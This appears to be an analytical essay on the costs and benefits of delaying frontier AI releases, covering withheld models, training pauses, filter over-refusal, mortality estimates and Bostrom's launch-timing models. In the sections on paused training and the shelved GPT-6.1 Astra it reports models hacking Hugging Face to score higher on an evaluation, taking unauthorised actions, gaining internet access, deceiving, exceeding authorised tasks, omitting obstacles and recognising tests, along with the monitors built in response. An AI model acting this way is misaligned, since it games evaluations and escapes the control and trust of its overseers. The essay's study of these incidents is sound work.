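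Of every 100 biology questions the filters diverted in June, the updated filters would have diverted about 15. Unless Anthropic had become more willing to accept danger, most of the other 85 were false alarms. This is the most informative figure in any of these cases on what users lost to caution. Readers could work out the total loss only if Anthropic also said how many questions the filters diverted and how much worse the weaker model's answers were.

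### What defenders did with the time

Amodei's main argument for the wait was that it let many companies strengthen their systems before AI models with strong hacking skills became widespread. Some of that work is documented. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws by April. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers repaired both.

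For many other flaws, Anthropic could publish only a cryptographic hash because no repair was ready. The hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew. Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose maintainers have to check each report and write the repair. If the maintainers cannot keep up, the number of flaws found will overstate the gain in safety.

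Even a count of repairs would overstate what withholding achieved, because the same partners could still have used the model to repair their software if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April. Withholding helped only with flaws that defenders repaired during the head start and that attackers with the model would otherwise have exploited first. If, for example, partners repaired 1,000 flaws in those nine weeks and attackers would have reached 50 of them sooner, the delay prevented attacks through only those 50. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can supply the real figures, and even they would have to guess how many flaws attackers would have exploited first.

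The head start was short. In June, Anthropic expected other developers to need 6 to 12 months to reach Mythos's class. Constantin reports that in October the company said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at one skill, exploiting flaws. That supports Anthropic's claim that defenders needed to hurry, but it also means that anyone who had not used the head start by October had largely lost it.

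On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the restriction was justified, and he endorsed giving the software industry time to prepare. His view carries some weight because he does not work for Anthropic, but he was judging the plan before he could know its results.

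### What Anthropic gave up

In his October post, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. On Mythos, he wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He added that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological filters as a selling point against it.

These are a chief executive's claims in an argument about his company's good faith. The dates support part of his account, since Anthropic had a product it could have sold widely but did not. It is less clear how much of its lead Anthropic lost. If Fable 5 was still the best public model when it was released, Anthropic kept at least some of its lead despite the wait.

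凤凰网 also noted that Amodei put no figure on the revenue lost or the risk avoided.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The next interruption came on June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

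The officials did not explain their concern in detail. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's filters. It reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws that experts already knew about, and found that other public models could discover the same flaws without one. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak therefore added very little risk. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company called the order disproportionate. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on July 1.

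This episode is the nearest thing to an experiment on the harm of going without a model, though it provides no evidence about capability thresholds. Customers lost a tool they had just begun to use, on a date that neither they nor Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic could compare how much work the same customers finished before June 12, during the 19 days without the model, and after July 1.

The answer would be rough. Few companies can reorganise their work around a new model in three days, so the comparison would mostly measure what early enthusiasts lost. It would miss slower benefits, such as a drug candidate that a laboratory might have identified a year later.

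### Paused training

In the summer of 2026, both leading developers stopped some of their training because of what their models had done. During an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause, which covered only some of its training.

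Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The company found that the model had still treated the test as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

OpenAI's pause comes closest to how a threshold is supposed to work. Before releasing its Astra model, the company found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in it, and "critical" was the higher of the two danger levels in its 2025 framework. But Altman attributed the pause to the break-in rather than to a test result.

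Both companies built new controls. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring tools, which alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and calls a human. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but that began in April and was not a result of the pause.

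Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls, and he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

Later events soon partly supported him. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's two weeks of work in August had therefore not fully closed off the internet. That work may still have been useful, for example if the new monitors caught the September incident sooner than staff would have. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

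Like other delays in training, these pauses took nothing from current users. Two weeks is at most a small part of the time between major models, so the pauses seem to have done the public little harm, even if they were expensive for companies whose costly computers sat idle or did other work.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Only OpenAI is known to have abandoned a planned release because the model did badly in safety tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 28) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

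This decision resembles a capability threshold because OpenAI compared test results with a standard and withheld the model. But a capability threshold concerns what a model is able to do, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it behaved. This difference affects how much users lose by waiting. A model that is dangerous because it is good at hacking may serve honest users perfectly well, and they lose all of that benefit when a developer withholds it. They lose less when the model exceeds its instructions or misreports its work, because those faults make it a worse product for them too.

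Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared such a model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His comment appears in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a September 29 collection of scientists' responses. Baronchelli favoured slowing deployment while research continued, but noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the company avoided a serious danger or only an embarrassing product.

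Users still had GPT-6 Astra during the delay, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, at most two months after the planned date.

It is less certain that they got a safer model in return. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. These results compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which preceded the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so they do not show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved model.

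Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had warned in September, in the same collection, that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem's cause. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when someone was testing it. That is some reason to worry, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in actual use.

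### Anthropic's delays in November

Amodei's essay of November 30 disclosed three delays, which some news reports conflated. Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented this as a postponed release. Johnson also quotes the essay's passage on the other two delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable ones. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

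The pause in releases is the one most likely to affect the public soon, since it delayed some models that Anthropic might otherwise have sold. The passage does not name those models or give their original launch dates, and without those details nobody can work out how long users waited or what they missed.

Anthropic said it postponed the training run because of a new requirement for higher standards of security and alignment. This resembles a threshold in that the company made the next step depend on meeting a condition, and Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. But the passage announcing the delay included no test that outsiders could use to tell whether Anthropic had met the condition.

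StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement on this scale.

Another cost is easier to observe. Rojas reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. A company might have spent idle weeks on something else anyway, but reassignment keeps skilled people off the next model for as long as they stay in their new jobs. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a good way to measure what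 a company in a race sacrifices, but it reveals little about what future users lose.

### The release that did not happen

Measuring the losses from a delay would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if the developer had gone ahead. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the public record is a poor guide to it.

The record is also selective, because outsiders mostly learn of delays when a developer announces them or a journalist finds out. A company that wants a reputation for caution has a reason to publicise a costly delay. It has less reason to mention a model it held back because it was too expensive to run, or one it released on time despite a warning from its staff. Eight cases from two companies therefore cannot show how often developers choose safety over speed.

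These cases show that a leading developer can keep a finished model off the market for two months or more and still have the best public model afterwards. That weakens the claim that any unilateral delay would ruin a developer's business. None of the cases comes close to testing whether a developer could wait a year.

The absence of disasters is harder to interpret. No catastrophe followed the release of Fable 5 in June, but it came with strong filters, and many defenders had already had months to prepare. We would expect this result whether the danger was small or the precautions worked. Deaths caused by delay are just as hard to trace.

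Developers could reduce the uncertainty about benefits by choosing some early users at random. Suppose 400 hospitals ask for early access to a withheld model and the developer can supervise only 200. It could pick the 200 at random and, three months later, compare how many software flaws the two groups had repaired. The difference would be a fair estimate of what the other 200 lost by waiting. Developers couldn't measure the harm avoided in the same way, because they would have to give the model to criminals.

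## How much good does a month's delay postpone?

Opponents of slowing AI down sometimes claim that each day of delay causes as many deaths as occur worldwide that day. According to Statistics Times' *world death and birth rate* (2025), which uses United Nations projections, about 172,975 people died each day in 2025, or 63 million over the year. If the claim were right, a month's delay would cause about 5.2 million deaths.

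The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rounds the figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that if the world forgoes superintelligence, 170,000 people will go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. The mathematician Haggstrom quotes this sentence in *full speed ahead* to show what drives Bostrom's conclusion that the gains from building superintelligence promptly outweigh even a fairly large risk of disaster. But the sentence is about a world that never builds superintelligence, not about what people lose when a company releases its next model in May instead of April.

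To blame a month's delay for every death that month, we would have to assume that AI can prevent all deaths, including those from war, car crashes and old age. We would also have to assume that the delayed model would prevent them, that nothing already on sale would have saved any of these people, and that the model would start saving people everywhere on the day it came out.

Bostrom assumes in his models that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, to about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. About 16,000 people a day would still die in a population of 8.2 billion, so even on his assumptions a day's delay would cause fewer deaths than the total number that day.

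He expects much less from AI that falls just short of this level. He thinks it is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take more time to reach patients worldwide. Every model that developers are known to have withheld belongs in this weaker group.

### A better estimate

A more realistic estimate starts with the same 5.2 million deaths a month and reduces the number in steps:

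Lives lost = deaths per month × preventable share × added share × pass-through × months of delay

The preventable share is the proportion of deaths that people could prevent with AI's help. The added share is the proportion of those deaths that the delayed model would avert but existing models could not. Pass-through is the fraction of the release delay that becomes a delay for patients, after trials, approval and manufacture.

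The percentages below are illustrations, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide in a month | 5.2 million | 5.2 million | 5.2 million |
| Preventable share | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Added share | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Pass-through | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Lives lost per month of delay | About 5 | About 1,000 | 26,000 |

In the middle case, AI could help prevent 520,000 of the month's deaths. Older models would miss 1 percent of those, or 5,200, that the new model would prevent. A one-month delay in deployment would delay the benefit to patients by only a fifth of a month, so it would cause 1,040 deaths. A three-month delay would cause three times as many.

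Even the high case is 0.5% of the 5.2 million in the popular claim. The estimate reaches 5.2 million only if all three percentages are 100.

The added share affects the result most because its range is the widest. Changing it from its low value to its high one, with the other inputs at their middle values, moves the result from 104 deaths to 5,200. Doing the same with pass-through moves the result from 260 to 2,600, and with the preventable share from 208 to 2,080. The added share's range is wide because nobody has measured how many lives one model saves compared with the model before it.

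The added share should describe the model once people have learned to use it, rather than in its first weeks on sale. Suppose a model comes out in May instead of April and its successor still replaces it in December. Users then have it for seven months instead of eight, and they lose the eighth month, when most of them would have been using it.

All this assumes that later models arrive on their original dates. If the whole sequence slips, the loss can be far larger.

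### Diagnosis

*Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk et al., 2018) estimated that poor care kills about 5 million people a year in low- and middle-income countries. That is roughly 8 percent of all deaths, close to the middle figure for the preventable share. AI advice could save only some of these people, because a correct diagnosis does little for a patient whose clinic has no surgeon or has run out of blood.

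In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of how well AI can diagnose illness. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). In each, a doctor or an AI system started with a few facts about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. One AI model supplied the answers from the original record, and another compared the final diagnosis with the documented one.

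Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors debating a case. It correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of the journal cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials diagnosed 36.1 percent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors without those materials scored 22 percent. On the emergency cases, which were more typical, the system scored 80.3 percent and the doctors 46.8 percent.

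An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), gives an example of what the panel contributes. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The language model alone suspected antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered what a patient might swallow in a hospital, asked about sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with tests that brought the total to $795.

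These are large differences, but simulated cases leave out much of medicine. The journal cases included no healthy patients or harmless complaints, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease the patient did not have. In a real clinic, such mistakes lead to needless tests and operations. The doctors also worked alone, though a generalist would normally send a baffling case to a specialist. A correct diagnosis saves a life only if the patient then gets a treatment that works, and the simulations did not measure what happened to patients.

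Microsoft plans to try the system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with doctors' assessments. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that the trial would begin with triage, or deciding which patients in an emergency waiting room need care first. Microsoft has not given a start date.

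The 2025 version also gives a rough idea of the added share. Twenty-one doctors, asked not to look anything up, averaged 19.9 percent on 56 of the journal cases. OpenAI's o3, a model anyone could already use, scored 78.6 percent on the full set without Microsoft's system and 81.9 percent with it. Going from an unaided generalist to o3 therefore added almost 59 correct diagnoses per 100 cases. Microsoft's system added about three more and cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735.

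This comparison is between two ways of using one model. A new model might add more, or it might add less because a model that already solves four cases in five leaves little room for improvement. Either way, a hospital that has never used AI for diagnosis would gain far more by adopting an existing model than it would lose by waiting for the next one.

Many hospitals are still waiting for better evidence about models that came out long ago. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in Science in which OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases. The summary, dated May 2026, still advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. M3 Global Research reports a separate 2026 study that found models tend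 to settle on a diagnosis too early when the evidence is uncertain. If testing and adoption take two years anyway, a month's delay in release may not change when a hospital starts using a model.

Patients who ask a chatbot directly don't have to wait for a hospital to adopt the new model, so a month's delay in deployment postpones the benefit to them by almost a month. How much they lose depends on how much better the new model's advice is.

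### New drugs

The length of drug trials doesn't reduce the harm of finding a drug a month later. Suppose a model identifies a drug in April instead of March, and trials, approval and manufacture then take exactly eight years. Patients still get the drug a month later than they would have. A queue can shorten that delay. If the hospital has no room for a trial before September, for example, the trial starts in September whether the model identifies the drug in March or in April.

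Long trials reduce the harm from delay in other ways. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so most of the drugs a model discovers will never save anyone. Another laboratory may also find the same drug or a better one over eight years. If so, the lost month may no longer matter by the time patients would have benefited.

The best-known drug to come out of AI research so far is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI tools helped choose both the protein it targets and the molecule itself. In a 71-patient trial published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.

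Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to choosing the molecule. It first gave the drug to people in late 2021, so human testing had taken three and a half years when the results appeared, and the company still needed a larger trial. A better model might have halved the 18 months, but it would have had much less effect on the years of testing.

AI might also save time by picking drugs that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that between 80 and 90 percent of these drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, much like other drugs. Few AI-discovered drugs had reached the second phase, and all of them came from older AI tools. But the result suggests that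 AI got better at designing safe molecules before it got better at predicting which ones would work, and better predictions would save more time and lives than safer molecules would.

### Could AI cure most diseases within ten years?

If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, the middle estimate above could be much too low for a delay that pushes back every later model.

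Amodei's forecast depends on AI far more capable than an improved chatbot. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January, he thought such AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. He also concedes that it may be limited by how quickly the physical world responds. For example, cells take days to grow in a dish no matter how fast a scientist thinks.

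Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect a small effect. A drug that works very well should get through trials faster, as the Covid vaccines did when regulators cleared them within a year.

The Covid vaccines could be tested faster than many cures will be, because the virus was spreading so quickly. Pfizer recorded 170 cases among about 43,000 trial participants within a few months, almost all in the placebo group. But in a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, healthy volunteers may take ten years to fall ill. AI could shorten such a trial only if it found an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably shows whether the drug is working, and regulators accepted it.

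Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and institutions take decades to adopt a powerful technology, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Their argument does not require AI itself to improve slowly, so rapid progress in models since then has not refuted it. It would be refuted only if patients started getting new treatments much sooner than they used to.

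Suppose Amodei is right, and the cures eventually prevent half of all deaths. If a month's delay in AI development made every cure arrive a month later, about 2.6 million people would die who would otherwise have lived, at least for some years. The popular claim is roughly the right size only in this case. Amodei would still slow down, because he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these assumptions, each year of delay would result in about 32 million deaths that the cures would have prevented. The next section considers whether the added safety would be worth that.

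Developers' actual delays have mostly been much smaller. Holding back a finished model for two months sets medicine as a whole back by less than that, because researchers keep using the previous model while the developer works on the next.

### Income and convenience

Most people use AI for ordinary work, and they lose time and money when it is delayed. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to estimate this loss by asking Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million users, that makes $8 billion a month, or $97 billion for 2024.

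This is the value of having AI at all, but a delay postpones only the improvement over the existing model. If a new model is worth 10 percent more to its users than the old one, a month's delay postpones about $800 million of benefits, or about $10 per user. If only one user in ten has tasks difficult enough for the improvement to matter, the total falls to $80 million. Both totals are probably too low today, because many more people use AI than in 2024 and they rely on it for more.

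Productivity studies also tend to compare having AI with not having it. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support workers in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). With an AI assistant, the workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers improved much more, while the most experienced gained little. A firm that already has such an assistant would forgo only part of that gain while waiting for a better one.

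### Refusing legitimate work

Caution continues to block some useful work after a model is released, because filters that stop dangerous requests will sometimes stop legitimate ones too. A virologist working on a vaccine may ask the same question as someone who wants to make a weapon, and a company testing its own servers may ask for the same program a thief would use.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper by a team led by Anthropic researchers, tested filters covering questions about weapons of mass destruction. In automated tests, the share of attempts that tricked the model into answering dropped from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In ordinary use, the filters raised the share of requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

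A filter that blocks 0.38 percent of requests has a negligible effect on most users. Even if each blocked request is a complete loss, a user loses as much in a year as if the developer had withheld the model for about a day and a half.

But refusals do not fall evenly on all users, and an average over them would hide almost all of the loss. Suppose that 1 percent of all requests concern biology and that every additional refusal is among them. The filter then blocks 38 percent of biology requests. For biologists, a year of this amounts to going without the model for more than four and a half months, longer than the public waited for a model of Mythos Preview's class.

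The real loss is smaller when blocked questions go to an older model, as they did with Fable 5, because the biologist still gets an answer. But it may be larger than a count of refusals indicates, because some researchers will stop asking or choose a different project. Anthropic's August update to its biology filters suggests that careful redesign can remove a large part of this loss. Developers have published far less about refusals in security work.

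### Who loses most

Bostrom writes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. The same applies to a cure. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of dying in the next month, compared with roughly 1 in 120 for an 85-year-old. The older person is therefore about 140 times as likely to die during a month's delay.

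Older people will also make up a growing share of those who die during a delay. According to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), 17 percent of deaths in 1995 were of people aged 80 or over, and the UN projects that more than half will be by the late 2050s. Counting years of life instead of lives will therefore give a lower estimate of the harm from delay, since someone saved at 85 may live another six years and a child another seventy. Counting years is common in health economics, but many people object that it treats older people's lives as worth less.

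In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity can take the time to build superintelligence properly and enjoy its benefits later, so it doesn't have to choose between gambling now and never having them. That is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but people who die during the delay would miss those benefits.

The effect of a delay on the poor is harder to judge. They have the most to gain from a cheap medical adviser, and Microsoft's researchers expected their system might help most in remote places with few doctors. But the newest models are expensive, and many poor people have no reliable internet connection. If a cheap version reaches them two years after the original, and its date depends on falling prices, a month's delay in the original may make no difference to them.

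Delay also postpones the ordinary harms a model would cause, so an estimate that counts only the lives it would save will overstate the loss from waiting. For example, a model that improves business letters can also make fraudulent ones more convincing. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AI reaches human level, they are more likely to rise than to fall, because dangerous uses could spread faster than new medicines.

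A month's delay also postpones job losses. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $5,000 a month with a model that costs $1,000. The firm gains $4,000 a month, and the clerk loses $5,000 a month until she finds other work. Delaying the model by a month costs the firm $4,000 and gives the clerk one more month's pay. She may avoid unemployment altogether if she uses that month to find another job, but if she doesn't know the model is coming, she will probably lose her job just as suddenly a month later.

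## How long a delay is worth its cost?

A developer that holds back a finished model must eventually decide when to stop waiting. The break-even rule is to wait another month as long as the harm that a month of safety work would prevent is greater than the benefits it would postpone. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the developer releases the model now, p′ the probability if it releases the model a month later, L the loss in a catastrophe, and B the benefits lost during the month. The developer should wait if

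(p − p′) × L > B

and release the model otherwise.

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and each month of work on safeguards removes 20 percent of the remaining risk. Each month of delay also leads to 1,000 deaths, the middle estimate in the previous section.

| Month of delay | Risk at the start of the month | Expected deaths prevented by waiting | Deaths caused by waiting |
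|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Second | 0.080% | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Third | 0.064% | 1,280 | 1,000 |
| Fourth | 0.051% | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Fifth | 0.041% | 819 | 1,000 |

The developer should wait four months. The delay then causes 4,000 deaths and the remaining risk adds about 4,100 expected deaths, for a total of about 8,100, compared with 10,000 expected deaths from an immediate release.

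A high risk alone does not justify waiting; the risk must also fall fast enough during the delay. If the same work removed only 5 percent of the risk each month, the first month of delay would prevent 500 deaths but cause 1,000. The rule assumes that the developer will eventually release the model. If the model's expected death toll exceeds the number of people it would save over its lifetime, the developer should not release it at all.

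A developer can also go wrong by looking only one month ahead. Waiting three months for a new filter that halves the risk would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, while the delay would lead to 3,000. A developer that considered only the first month would see no improvement and release the model too soon.

Philosophers and economists have mostly applied this reasoning to the extreme case of AI that might end either ageing or humanity. Their answers range from no delay to millions of years, largely because they disagree about what to include in L and B.

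### If future people count fully

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying settlement of the stars. The group of galaxies around our own has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over faster progress, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts for years or decades. If humanity could use the stars for 1 billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1 percent of that time, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. He therefore concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same calculation, a month's delay is worthwhile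 if it lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 12 billion.

The conclusion assumes that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist, and that a life in a million years matters as much as a life today. Bostrom thought it could hold under some discounting of the future, but even a modest discount rate greatly shortens the acceptable delay. For someone who values each year 1 percent less than the year before, the entire future is worth about 100 times as much as the present year, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year.

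The argument also doesn't apply to every danger that a capability threshold covers. A cyberattack that killed 10,000 people would be terrible, but humanity would still have a billion years ahead of it. And by the same calculation, a delay that raised the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 12 billion would not be worth it.

Bostrom also considered the view that only people who already exist, or will exist regardless, matter. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. If some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, someone who holds this view would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before that future arrives.

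### If only people now alive count

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy and the median age. With it, everyone would have a healthy 20-year-old's death rate, about 0.07 percent a year, and would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

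(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 67 percent.

Few people face a choice between launching AI now and never launching it, so Bostrom next assumes that safety work reduces the launch risk over time. Someone who waits a year has a 1 in 40 chance of dying first and missing the 1,400 years, but faces a safer launch if they survive. Either death would take away the same long life, so waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work removes more risk than the year adds. To break even, safety work must remove about 2.4 percentage points of risk a year when the launch risk is already low, and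 less when it is high, because a person who dies while waiting might have died in the launch anyway.

In symbols, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
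|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The longest justified delays occur when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, people die during a delay that barely improves safety, and if it is very fast, most of the improvement arrives early and there is little reason to keep waiting.

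When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent a year, the distant centuries of a long life count for much less, so there is less reason to hurry. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 5 percent yearly progress, the discount lengthens the best wait from 8.8 years to 15.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to 5.7 years.

Assuming an even better future shortens the best wait only up to a point. With 20 percent yearly progress and the same starting risk and discount rate, the best wait would be more than four years even if life afterwards were infinitely good, because waiting improves a person's chance of reaching that life.

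Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. He bases the strength of this reluctance on health economics studies and finds that it moderately lengthens the waits.

### Why go fast and then pause?

The table above is based on the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then test that system and use its abilities in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little progress after that.

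Suppose the risk is 20 percent, and a year of safety work would cut it to 19 percent if done before the system exists but to 6 percent if done afterwards. The same number of people die during the year of delay in either case, but waiting after the system exists removes 14 percentage points of risk instead of one, so that is the better time to delay.

This is why Bostrom would move quickly towards the capability and then pause before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, he would even speed up the earlier stage to begin the productive late stage sooner.

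Speeding up is much harder to justify than pausing late. It is right only if the late burst of progress happens and the developer stops to use it. If a developer hurried to the capability and then found its safety researchers no more productive than before, it would have given up the early work for nothing.

He also considers what to do when nobody knows the starting risk. In this version of the model, researchers test the system each time they reduce its risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. The tests can separate a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans after a bad result.

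### Objections to counting only the living

Many readers objected that Bostrom's choice of whose lives to count largely determines his answer. If extinction matters only because it kills the people now alive, a large chance of extinction can be worth accepting for a small chance of near-immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this the right view overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies.

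Even a little concern for later generations can justify a longer delay. One commenter asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a fifth of it each year. By Bostrom's formula, a purely self-interested population should then wait 7.3 years and launch at a risk of 9.8 percent. A population willing to give up that tenth could wait about 15 years and launch at a risk of 1.7 percent.

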